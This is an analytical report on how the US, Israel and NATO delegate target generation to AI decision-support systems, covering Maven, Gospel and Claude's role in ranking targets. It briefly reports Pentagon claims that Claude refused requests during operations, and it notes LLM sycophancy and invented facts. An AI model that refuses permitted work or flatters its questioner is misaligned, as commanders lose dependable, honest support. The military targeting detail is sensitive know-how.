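# How Much Target Generation Allied Militaries Delegate to AI Decision-Support Systems

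## How a strike target is produced and where software enters

Targeting is how armed forces decide what to attack, with which weapon and on whose authority. Analysts gather information about an enemy, staff officers turn some of it into proposed targets, lawyers and commanders check the proposals, and someone with the necessary rank approves a strike. Over the past decade, armed forces have begun to hand parts of this work to AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS), software that analyses data and offers assessments or options to a person who decides.

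The United States, Israel, the United Kingdom and NATO all use or are building such software, but they do not all delegate the same parts of the work to it. One force may let a program only mark vehicles in a satellite image, while another may also let it propose the target and suggest which bomb to use. Forces can also differ over who must check the output and who may give approval. These differences matter most when allies fight together, as the United States and Israel did in the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

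The allies define targeting in similar terms. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper for the London defence institute RUSI, compares the British, American and NATO definitions. All three include selecting and prioritising targets, and the American and NATO definitions add matching a response to each. The response can be a missile, a cyber operation or a leaflet, but we consider only physical strikes here. According to the paper, software has become attractive because a large war can demand hundreds of targets daily, whereas counter-terrorism campaigns might produce one planned operation every few weeks, plus several quick strikes a day.

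### One launcher, six phases

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides targeting into a cycle of six phases. Suppose, for example, that NATO is at war with a state that has mobile launchers for short-range ballistic missiles, and one launcher is in a shed at the edge of a town.

In phase one, governments and senior commanders set limits. The North Atlantic Council, which represents the member governments, approves broad "target sets" such as missiles or air defences. The commander of the joint task force, who runs the operation, selects the sets that matter for the campaign. A targeting annex to the operation plan specifies who may approve which strikes and how staff must identify targets and estimate harm to civilians. These rules, set before anyone has noticed the launcher, determine much of what can happen to it.

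Phase two, target development, begins for our launcher when an analyst spots a long, heavy vehicle beside the shed. In basic development, analysts must identify, locate and describe the vehicle and establish its function and significance. They then work out how losing this launcher would affect the enemy's missile force and how that force might compensate. Next, intelligence staff check whether the intelligence is accurate, a step called quality control, which they coordinate at least one command level above the task force. If the launcher meets the standard, it goes on a candidate list to await what NATO calls validation, which operations staff lead. They ask whether a strike would serve the commander's aims, whether it would comply with international law and the rules of engagement, and whether the sources are credible. Validation in the wider sense includes both checks and means making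 sure that a proposed target is what the data suggest, that the information is still current and that forces may lawfully attack it.

A launcher that passes review goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if commanders attach conditions, such as when it may be attacked. A hospital two streets away should already be on the no-strike list, which covers objects protected by international law or policy. NATO draws the first entries on the no-strike list from the same database that supplies its potential targets, so an out-of-date record can cause errors in either list.

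In phase three, specialists measure the launcher's coordinates precisely enough for a guided munition, work out which munition would destroy it, and prepare a collateral damage estimate, which covers the likely harm to civilians and civilian objects. NATO has no method of its own for this estimate and uses the American one. Certified analysts look at what stands near the target, then model different weapons, methods and times of attack to reduce the risk. The estimate is meant to help the commander judge whether the harm would be excessive, and NATO states that it cannot replace the commander's judgement. NATO also admits that it lacks some of the automated tools for this phase and relies on its members for them.

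Staff now put the launcher forward for the joint prioritised target list. NATO uses the word "nominate" both for this step, which follows validation, and for the earlier step when someone first proposes an object as a candidate. Both uses fit the plain meaning of target nomination, which is formally proposing a person, object or place for inclusion on a target list. A report that a program "nominates targets" could therefore mean either that it suggests things for analysts to investigate or that it fills the list from which a commander chooses what to strike.

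The commander decides in phase four. An approved prioritised list counts as a formal order to the air, land and sea components to attack the targets on it. The power to approve an attack on a given kind of target is called target engagement authority. If the expected civilian harm exceeds what the task force commander may accept, the case goes to a higher headquarters. A country whose aircraft would fly the mission can still refuse to take part.

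Phase five turns the list into orders and missions. The duty to check continues during this phase, and the people carrying out the attack should cancel or suspend it if they learn that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. In phase six, assessment, staff study whether the strike destroyed the launcher and how that affected the missile force. They then recommend another attack or take the launcher off the list, and the cycle starts again.

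### Planned targets and moving ones

So far the launcher has stood still, so striking it would be deliberate targeting, in which the staff know the target exists and plan the strike in advance. They can schedule the strike for a set time or keep it "on call", with no time fixed. Deliberate targeting also lets a force build a target bank, a stored list of developed targets, often with munitions already assigned.

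Now suppose the launcher drives off at night and a drone spots it on a country road. Dynamic targeting means finding or locating targets during operations and then striking them, usually within the current 24-hour period. NATO uses a shorter sequence here: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. Sensors detect the vehicle, staff establish what and where it is, and a drone keeps it in view. The single "target" step covers the collateral damage restrictions, the choice of weapon and the final approval.

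To save time, commanders make some decisions beforehand. NATO's doctrine includes a sample table for time-sensitive targets, and one row covers a launcher loaded with a Scud, a Soviet-designed ballistic missile. The row gives the task force commander authority to approve the strike and ranks the launcher above all planned targets. If the launcher comes within range of NATO forces or key infrastructure, forces are to attack it immediately with any available asset. In the same table, a strike on a dangerous anti-aircraft system needs only a component commander's approval, while a strike on the enemy's political leaders needs approval from NATO's supreme commander in Europe.

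With the table, much of the judgement is made in advance. Senior people have already decided that a loaded launcher within range is worth attacking. The staff on duty still have to establish that this vehicle is such a launcher, that it is in range, and that nothing about this road at this moment rules out a strike. They would understandably want software for those checks, but a mistaken identification would do serious harm because the decision that such a target is worth attacking has already been made.

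### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Software can do part of the work in almost every phase. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish between systems that describe, systems that predict and systems that recommend, and note that one system may do all three. For the launcher, a program might flag the vehicle in an image, forecast where it will drive next, or propose it as a target and suggest an aircraft. Blanchard and Bruun think that help with setting the overall aims of a campaign is still mostly an aspiration. They place current and near-future uses in the later work of finding and ranking targets, tracking them, choosing weapons and judging the damage. One American start-up has advertised a chatbot for choosing the munition.

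Much of this is target generation, the work of turning data into proposed targets, from first detection to an option ready for approval. An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, selects and engages targets without further human intervention once it is activated. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of long-range anti-ship missiles that can pick out a particular vessel from a group, within limits that people set before launch. An autonomous weapon thus works rather like the process in the Scud row of NATO's table, but without the duty staff. People describe the type of target in advance, and the machine determines whether an object fits the description.

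The two kinds of system also cause harm in different ways. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a milk lorry for the launcher attacks the lorry unless something stops it. Blanchard and Bruun point out that when a decision-support system makes the same mistake, a person must first believe the output and then act on it. That is a real safeguard in principle, but its value depends on whether the person has the time, information and inclination to disagree.

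In practice, the line between the two can depend on a setting. The American Patriot air-defence system uses the same hardware in a manual mode, in which a human operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that which category a system falls into often depends on its configuration, the rules of engagement and the command arrangements around it.

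Newer software brings target selection and the strike closer together. The American Maven Smart System lets a user pick a detected target, compare the available weapons and order the strike in one interface, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Rozouvan (2026), in *Special Report*, for the defence publisher Janes, draws on conversations with representatives of Palantir, the company that built Maven. They indicated that parts of Palantir's software can run so automatically that, once a human operator approves a target, the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In one example, the software sent a message over Link 16, a military data link, to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved and passed on targeting information from a phone or tablet. Palantir's UK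 defence lead said that a human stays in the loop and that the armed forces choose how far to automate, within legal bounds. This is a vendor's account of its own product, so it is better evidence of what the software can do than of what any army allows it to do.

Officials disagree about whether such a system is a weapon. Palantir officials say that sending coordinates to a fighter jet is different from releasing a munition. General Christopher Donahue of the US Army, asked whether Maven was a weapons system, answered "Oh, absolutely", according to the news site Hvylya, which cites an article by Katrina Manson in WIRED.

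The one-click arrangement is still decision support under the definitions above, because a person approves each particular target. The company's distinction also has some merit, at least where a pilot must still fire. But a single click now both approves the target and dispatches the order. In NATO's six phases these are separate steps, and the people who work between them might notice a problem. If a force configured the software to proceed without the click, the same chain of sensor, program and missile would meet the definition of an autonomous weapon system.

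### Why "human in the loop" is too coarse

Officials and companies often say that their systems keep a human in the loop. This is true of every decision-support system by definition, so it does not show whether militaries delegate more to one system than to another.

Two headquarters hunting the same launcher can use software very differently. In the first, a program draws boxes around vehicles in drone video, and analysts do everything else over several hours. In the second, a program finds the vehicle, labels it a launcher, puts it at the top of a list, selects an aircraft and shows an officer a button to approve the strike. Both have a human in the loop, but the officer in the second sees only what earlier automated steps have let through. Blanchard and Bruun note that a system that ranks targets influences which ones its user looks at in the first place. Wood and colleagues add that a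 program that processes intelligence and one that recommends targets may make the same errors, but an error in a recommended target is much closer to a strike.

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, addressed this problem with a scale of ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. At successively higher levels, it suggests one course of action, carries out its suggestion if the human approves, or gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. At the highest level, it ignores the human. Palantir's one-click example would sit near the middle, at the level where the machine acts after approval. But the scale gives a whole system a single score, which would hide the second headquarters' automated searching and ranking.

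*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) rates automation separately for four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each function can sit anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system can be described as highly automatic at gathering sensor data but barely automatic at choosing what to do.

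The model can also be used to decide how much to automate. The main test is how a given level of automation affects people's mental workload, situational awareness, complacency and skills. Further criteria are the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. These criteria give a reason to treat the steps of targeting differently, though they don't provide a formula. Wrongly approving a lorry as a target may kill its driver, while wrongly boxing one in a video feed wastes some of an analyst's time.

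### A grid for comparing allies

The four functions become four steps when adapted to target generation. Detection covers data acquisition and the first part of the analysis. Nomination turns the analysis into a formal proposal. Weapon matching produces the options for action, and approval is the choice itself. The fit with the 2000 model is loose at the end because carrying out the attack is mainly the job of the weapon and its crew. The grid includes this stage only where approving a target also sends it to a weapon, as in the one-click case.

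For each step there are three questions to put to any ally's system. The launcher supplies the examples.

| Step | What does the machine complete? | What must a person check? | Who may approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks a vehicle, or also labels it a launcher and tracks it | That the vehicle is a launcher and is where the data place it | Whoever may accept the detection as intelligence |
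| Nomination | Suggests an object to investigate, or places it on a target list | Military function, sources, age of the data, no-strike entries | The validation board or another authority that controls the list |
| Weapon matching | Lists available weapons, or ranks them and estimates the damage | Coordinates, expected civilian harm, whether a less harmful option exists | Whoever may put the option before a commander |
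| Approval | Displays the option, or also sends the order once someone accepts it | That the target is still there, still lawful and within delegated limits | The holder of target engagement authority |

The first column gives the degree of autonomy, meaning how much of a given step the machine completes before a person must act. Each row has its own value, and a high value in one row implies nothing about the next. The table includes the other two columns because the same software can be used under a strict procedure or a lax one. In Palantir's one-click example, Rozouvan says that a human approves the target and software passes it on, but not what the human must examine first or how senior that human has to be. Each army would decide those requirements.

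### Who counts as an ally

Strictly speaking, an ally is a state bound by treaty to help defend another. NATO's members are allies in this sense and share a targeting doctrine, though some accept it with reservations. The United States, for example, defines a target more narrowly than NATO does and reserves the right to follow its own doctrine in coalition operations.

Israel is an ally in a looser sense. It is a close military partner of the United States and has fought beside it, but the two have no mutual-defence treaty and Israel is not in NATO. Ukraine is a supported partner. NATO members arm it and help it fight, but they have no treaty duty to defend it as they would a member. A comparison limited to treaty allies would leave out Israel's part in the campaign against Iran and the war in Ukraine. Tollast and colleagues see significant progress in both conflicts in linking sensors and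 weapons across land, sea and air.

The distinction affects targeting in practice. NATO expects partners to join its coalitions in a crisis, but its target material is routinely classified NATO SECRET, so its military headquarters has to look into what access each partner can have. A partner may also have to send a representative with the authority to approve strikes quickly and, if the fighting is on its own territory, provide its own list of places that nobody may strike.

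## From sensor images to ranked strike options in the American Maven system

American targeting software is well suited to finding the launcher on the country road because it is visible on camera. In target generation by recognition, a program searches images and other sensor data for objects that resemble what a military wants to find, such as tanks, ships or missile launchers. The main American platform for this work, the Maven Smart System (MSS), automates some targeting steps much more fully than others.

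### Two systems called Maven

Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, approved Project Maven in April 2017 to bring AI into military use quickly. Its first task was to search drone video. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a history of the project, describes five people watching drone feeds all day and still missing a lot (Bateman and Manson, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Carnegie Endowment podcast, 2026). Google supplied some of the early algorithms but did not renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. MSS grew out of another idea, which Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine who ran the project, took to Palantir. He wanted a digital map on which a user could click a white dot, take its coordinates and attack.

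The name Maven now covers two related systems. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images for the US government, runs NGA Maven to detect objects in those images. The Maven Smart System (MSS) displays those detections alongside other data. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office has overseen MSS since a reorganisation ordered in March 2026.

A Pentagon official put the number of Maven Smart System (MSS) users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Most of these users probably don't choose targets. The Marine Corps, which opened MSS to all its commands in October 2026, also uses it to file routine situation reports (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

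### From a data feed to a strike order

In 2024 the MSS deployment at US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. Such systems use drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and written reports. Much of the equipment that produces this data uses its own format, so analysts used to consult several unconnected systems and even printouts from different terminals. Cukor estimated that they spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. MSS now gathers the data and displays it on one map. People still decide which sources to connect, and open-source feeds need authorisation before they are added.

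Next, computer-vision models search the images. Engineers train these models on pictures in which people have marked the objects of interest, until the models can mark similar objects in new pictures. If a drone films the launcher, a labeled yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. The models do nearly all the work at this step because there are too many images for people to review. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day's images from its satellites. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says that commanders once waited hours for new satellite images and now get them within minutes, with detections already marked, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*.

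A person then reviews the label. CSIS describes this review as quick and straightforward, which helps with a backlog but may make it easy to agree too fast. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) recounts Manson's story of an Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged each object.

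Even a careful reviewer at this stage determines only whether the object in the box is a launcher. Validation in NATO doctrine covers much more, including whether the sources are credible and whether a strike would be lawful. An official who says that humans validate Maven's detections may mean only that they check the label.

To become a target, the launcher has to pass the remaining checks. The fullest public account of this stage comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed MSS with software companies. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) observed one of the events and interviewed participants. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes a process in which staff identify and locate possible targets, narrow them down to those that are lawful and valid, rank them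 and assign them to firing units. In that version, MSS did much of the administrative work of nomination, highlighting images for the analysts and passing requests up the chain of command, while soldiers chose the targets and made most of the judgements.

Weapon matching is more automated. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target and compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm can propose and rank these options. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, an Arms Control Association article, that Stanley said MSS also generates courses of action covering the direction of attack and the munition. A person then picks one.

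The three criteria in the demonstrations, time, distance and fuel, do not account for civilians. If one aircraft could reach the launcher in six minutes with a large bomb and another in fifteen minutes with a small one, the ranking would tend to favour the first, even if houses stood beside the road. MSS can show where civilians are, and the version in operational use may well include more criteria than the demonstrations do. But staff who relied on the ranking as demonstrated would have to consider the collateral damage estimate separately, after seeing which option ranked first.

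Once the user has chosen a weapon, the same interface sends the order. Software can fill in and transmit the correctly formatted message, which *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) gives as an example of what an AI-DSS automates. A person still gives the approval. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that General Donahue, who used to command the 18th Airborne Corps, told Manson that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated". Donahue's forecast contradicts Cooper's statement if it includes approval.

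Finally, drones or satellites observe the result. MSS displays their images and stores the damage assessments, while analysts judge whether the strike destroyed the launcher. If it didn't, the launcher can go back on the list.

### How often the detections are right

All of these steps depend on the yellow box, so it matters how often the box is wrong. The published figures are old and do not all measure the same thing.

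*Operationalizing Project Maven*, published in Trajectory Magazine, reports that an algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy a week into Maven's first combat trials, around the end of 2017. Kraus's review of Manson's book describes much worse results in the early deployment in Somalia, where special operations troops found the software useless and disconnected it. After a contractor helped them get more out of it, more than half of its detections were still wrong, although it once spotted a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

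These accounts may come from different moments or different algorithms, but both could be true of a single algorithm, because a model can find most of the real targets even when most of its detections are wrong. Suppose that ten of the 10,000 vehicles in a set of images are launchers, and that a model finds nine of them but mistakes one in a hundred of the other vehicles for a launcher. It would mark about 109 vehicles as launchers, and roughly 100 of those labels would be wrong. At the same error rates, the share of wrong labels is higher for rarer targets, and mobile launchers are rare.

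In the best-known comparison with people, which dates from 2024 or earlier, Maven correctly identified objects in tests about 60 percent of the time, while analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps managed 84 percent. The analysts could not have looked at nearly as many images, however. The comparison also leaves out the arrangement that the Army uses, in which the software searches first and an analyst checks what it finds. The analyst can discard false alarms but will not catch a launcher that the software missed, unless someone happens to look at that image.

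Performance also depends on where and when the images are taken. When the 18th Airborne Corps helped Ukraine in early 2022, the algorithms were not adapted to snow or tanks, according to Manson. Staff gathered more satellite images and asked the technology companies to retrain the algorithms overnight. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon programme noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Probasco also reports that operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall.

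That is encouraging, because it means some users did not simply trust the machine and could tell when it was failing. Failures are easier to spot in an exercise, where the organisers know where the practice targets are. In a war, an analyst may not learn for days, if ever, that a box was wrong.

Newer official statements give figures for speed and volume. NGA's deputy director, Brett Markham, told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that NGA Maven produces millions of detections and has more than 30,000 active users. He said military commands had in some cases reported that the system cut the time needed to detect an object of interest by as much as 80 percent (Markham, 2026). His testimony gives no error rate. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* refers to high accuracy and to improving models to meet or exceed human detection, but gives no figures for either.

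The 60 percent figure may no longer hold in 2026, because computer vision has improved and the programme has had years to collect better training data. But even a low error rate matters at high volume. If one detection in a hundred is wrong, a million detections contain 10,000 errors.

### Intelligence that no analyst has handled

NGA has begun to send out some products that no analyst has checked, although such checks are the usual defence of imperfect detection. In June 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, said that it was already circulating images and analysis labelled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* quotes him as saying that "no human hands" take part. The products were reaching senior readers, and Whitworth mentioned commanders, the defence secretary and the president as people who needed to know how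 the agency had made them.

Along with a warning, the label includes a small matrix showing whether a machine interpreted the image, sent out the product, or both. A commander can therefore tell whether an analyst made the finding and software only distributed it, or no analyst has seen it. Whitworth added that in targeting, warning and safety of navigation, a human may still need to double-check the model's output.

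The United States therefore sometimes lets the machine complete the whole step in the first row of the grid. Staff at the receiving headquarters still have to nominate the launcher before it goes on a target list, but they may be the first people to look at the evidence, and they may have less experience reading satellite images than NGA's analysts. The label protects them only if it stays attached when they copy the detection into another system or a briefing slide.

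The pressure to automate more will probably grow. Lieutenant General Bredenkamp, who now leads NGA, said in a statement to Congress that the volume of data the agency takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. Markham said that automated tools for spotting changes, features and patterns already do about 30 percent of basic analytic work. However, ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* notes that algorithms have a limited ability to interpret context. For example, a model may correctly label a long vehicle with a tube on its back, but an analyst might notice that it is parked outside a museum.

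### Twenty people doing the work of two thousand

The most quoted figure about MSS comes from Probasco, who wrote in 2024 that the 18th Airborne Corps had used the system to match the performance of the targeting cell for urgent strikes in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in American military history. The corps did so with roughly 20 people in its cell, compared with more than 2,000 staff for the Iraq cell.

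The comparison is between an exercise and a war. Scarlet Dragon started with basic simulations and progressed to live fire at practice targets. The soldiers were under time pressure, but no enemy was hiding the targets, jamming the sensors or moving among civilians. A unit can also prepare for an exercise on a known date, whereas the 2003 cell had to work for weeks against whatever targets emerged.

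The two numbers also may not count the same people. The 20 are members of a cell, but the 2,000 are staff from whom a cell "benefitted", which could include many people outside it. At least 21 companies helped develop MSS, and Probasco's team saw company engineers working alongside the soldiers during exercises, teaching them the system and collecting complaints. Others had to label training images, maintain the networks and write the algorithms. If the 20 excludes all these people, part of the reduction in staff comes from moving work out of the cell. Sensors and communications also improved greatly between 2003 and the exercises, which would have saved some labour even without AI.

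The claim became stronger as it was repeated. In 2024 Probasco wrote that the corps had demonstrated an "ability to match" the earlier cell. Two years later, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco wrote that 20 people in 2022 had done targeting work that required 2,000 in 2003, and they used "20 do the work of 2,000" as a benchmark for what AI might achieve in other military tasks. Neither version includes the number of targets that were wrong.

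MSS very likely still saves a lot of work. By Stanley's account, it replaced between six and ten separate systems, which reduces the need to retype coordinates from one screen to another. Whitworth also reported substantially shorter targeting times in Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025), though again from exercises. These accounts best support a gain in collecting data and passing it on. They offer much less evidence that 20 people can examine as many targets as 2,000 could, with equal care.

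### What language models add

From late 2024, MSS users could also work with Claude, a large language model from the American company Anthropic. Large language models are programs trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions and draft documents. Manson told Bateman that they speed up the work after targets are found, but do not find targets through computer vision themselves.

Part of that work is reading text, and Terrill reports that the Pentagon uses Maven to process about six million pages a day. A language model can summarise such material or answer an analyst's questions about it. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that the models can also take in thousands of computer-vision detections and look for patterns over time. In the launcher example, an analyst might ask which sheds long vehicles have visited at night during the past month.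 A person could answer that by searching the detections, but it would take much longer.

The models can also help decide which targets go on the list. According to Klare, commanders could use Claude within MSS to generate target lists by category, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank the entries by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. This delegates more to the software than in Scarlet Dragon, where soldiers chose the targets and the software passed on their requests. Used this way, the software nominates targets as well as detecting them, though a person still has to accept the list.

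Ranking targets also changes what the reviewer has to check. Anyone with some training can compare a yellow box with the picture underneath it. Checking why one missile battery ranks above another is harder, because the ranking depends on many documents and on a judgement about their importance. Manson lists several known weaknesses of language models, including invented facts and a tendency to agree with the questioner. An officer who asks for evidence that a building is a command post may get a persuasive case for it, when a neutral question would have brought out the doubts.

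An anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Some accounts give the underlying figures of 1,000 and 5,000 targets per hour and others per day. The daily figures are almost certainly right, since 5,000 targets an hour would mean 120,000 a day, which is hard to believe. GZERO Media, presenting an interview with Manson, reports that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 a day with them. The hourly version may come from a separate Army goal, which Probasco describes, of making 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss.

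Even with the right unit, the 5,000 figure is hard to interpret, because "process" could mean anything from displaying a candidate to finishing its file. The war with Iran offers only a rough check. Stanley said that Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Forces may consider many more targets than they attack, so this doesn't refute the 5,000 figure. But it suggests that the supply of targets was not the main limit on the campaign, and that a fivefold increase in processing need not mean five times as many strikes. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson also cautions that the thousand targets struck on the first day were not necessarily the result of AI.

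### When a supplier sets the limit

Armed forces normally decide for themselves how much to delegate to a machine, but in 2026 Anthropic tried to keep some control over that decision. It had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and it signed a contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Its terms restricted the use of Claude for mass surveillance within the United States and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the two sides renegotiated, the Pentagon wanted to drop these restrictions and allow "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused.

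On 3 March 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The designation goes further than ending a contract because Pentagon contractors can also be told to remove Claude from the products they supply. President Trump separately ordered all federal agencies to phase out Claude within six months.

Anthropic held that language models were not ready for fully autonomous weapons and needed more testing. It did not object to supporting lethal operations in general, and Claude was part of MSS during the war with Iran. Manson reports that the talks came close to agreement and that the dispute was partly over the word "appropriate". Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Manson reads as implying supervision more than a human decision about each strike. A company that wanted a person to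 approve every attack could reasonably have found that wording too weak. In court, Anthropic also argued that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI policy.

The Pentagon's main argument was about reliability in combat. It cited one agency where Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions, and a possible operation that Anthropic said would have breached the model's terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the Pentagon's argument that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, also said that the Pentagon had come to depend on a single AI supplier for classified work and could not easily switch. This is a serious concern for any military, whatever one thinks of the particular restrictions,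 because an unexpected refusal in the middle of a strike is much harder to handle than a known limit that a commander can plan around.

The courts have split, largely because the two laws define the risk differently. On 27 August a federal court in California struck down the first designation, which was made under a law about the risk of an "adversary" compromising a system. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law covers manipulation by "any person". The majority held that the government did not have to show hostile intent, but the dissenting judge thought that it did.

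The majority's reasoning covers more than contract terms. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery. The court still found a risk because Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The law firm also notes that Anthropic had resolved the refusals the court cited. Under this ruling, limiting delegation may count as a security risk whether the supplier does it through contract terms or through how it trains the model to respond.

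As of mid-November 2026, Anthropic had challenged the Washington ruling, but the second designation remained in force. Contractors must remove Claude when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide models on classified networks. In June, CSIS found it unclear which of them, if any, would replace Claude in MSS. Palantir says its software can work with various models.

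The dispute had little to do with how MSS generates targets today. Anthropic's restriction would have applied if the Pentagon had used Claude in a system that attacked without a person approving the target, which is the last row of the grid. It allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to sort detections, draw up target lists and rank them. Michael has said the Pentagon will never again rely on one model, and once it has several that can do the same job, a single company's refusal will constrain it less.

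## Target lists built from records of people and buildings in Israel

An analyst who doubts the yellow box Maven has drawn around a launcher can check the image, because a launcher is recognisable by sight. The launcher's driver is harder to find. At home and out of uniform he looks like his neighbours, but his records might identify him. They could show that his phone was near the shed on the nights the launcher moved, that he often calls two known missile officers, and that he has changed SIM cards three times this year.

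Target generation by inference uses records of people and buildings to estimate which ones are linked to an armed group. Software finds patterns that known members share, then looks for the same patterns in everyone else's records. The result is a probability, with no image to check it against. A mechanic who repairs a launcher would have much the same records as its driver, and so would the driver's brother if he borrowed the driver's phone.

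Israel's use of this method in Gaza is the best-documented case. The evidence comes mainly from soldiers who spoke anonymously to journalists and from official statements by the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), and the two conflict on important points.

### How the target bank ran out

Israel began to collect targets systematically after the Yom Kippur war of 1973, when Soviet-made air defences badly damaged its air force. According to The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines*, the air force responded by gathering and combining data on enemy missile batteries, and this contributed to a decisive victory over Syria in 1982. Missile batteries suit this method because they are large, emit radar signals and have no civilian use.

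During the 34-day war in 2006 against Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, Israeli generals complained that the target bank was empty. Amos Yadlin, then head of military intelligence, extended the air-defence methods to every kind of target. Eventually the chief of staff had a bound list of targets belonging to Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, and could choose a target from it within minutes of a rocket launch. In 2019 Israel announced a targeting directorate to fill the bank before a war started. The directorate has hundreds of soldiers and analysts, according to a commentary by Noah Sylvia for RUSI.

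Filling the target bank by hand was slow. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, found that analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources and keep the information current. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target before it entered the bank. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the machine produced 100 a day.

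Kohavi's second figure, 100 targets a day, can't be a steady rate of approved targets. At that rate, the IDF would have approved 5,000 targets in 50 days, and it had been using the software in operations since 2021. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, retells an exchange first published in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. Two days after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, told ministers that Israeli aircraft had already hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the number was not 5,000, and Halevi replied that there weren't that many approved targets. The figure of 100 a day probably describes the busiest days of a war, or counts suggestions that no officer had yet approved.

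The shortage did not last. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets. Ben Daniel, a fierce critic of the war, argues that Israel's leaders already intended mass killing and that AI supplied the means. Whatever the leaders intended, the demand for targets came from people. Netanyahu wanted more strikes, and according to Israeli intelligence officers the army had decided that every member of Hamas's military wing was now a target, regardless of rank. Earlier lists of people the army was allowed to kill in their homes had named a few dozen senior men. Analysts using the old method could hardly have built files on tens of thousands.

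### Gospel, for buildings and sites

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests physical targets such as tunnels, rockets and buildings. Yossi Sariel, who took command of the signals-intelligence unit 8200 in 2021, championed its development. The software combines the output of hundreds of smaller algorithms that search what soldiers call "the pool", a shared store of intercepted conversations, satellite images, social media data and other intelligence.

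Some of this work is image recognition, much like Maven's. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried a rocket, and the tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. An ordinary block of flats has no such feature, so an analyst has to link it to Hamas through evidence about who uses it and for what.

The IDF (2024), in an account updated in October 2026, says that Gospel only suggests which objects an analyst should investigate. The analyst must independently examine the sources behind the suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. An operational commander then decides whether to strike.

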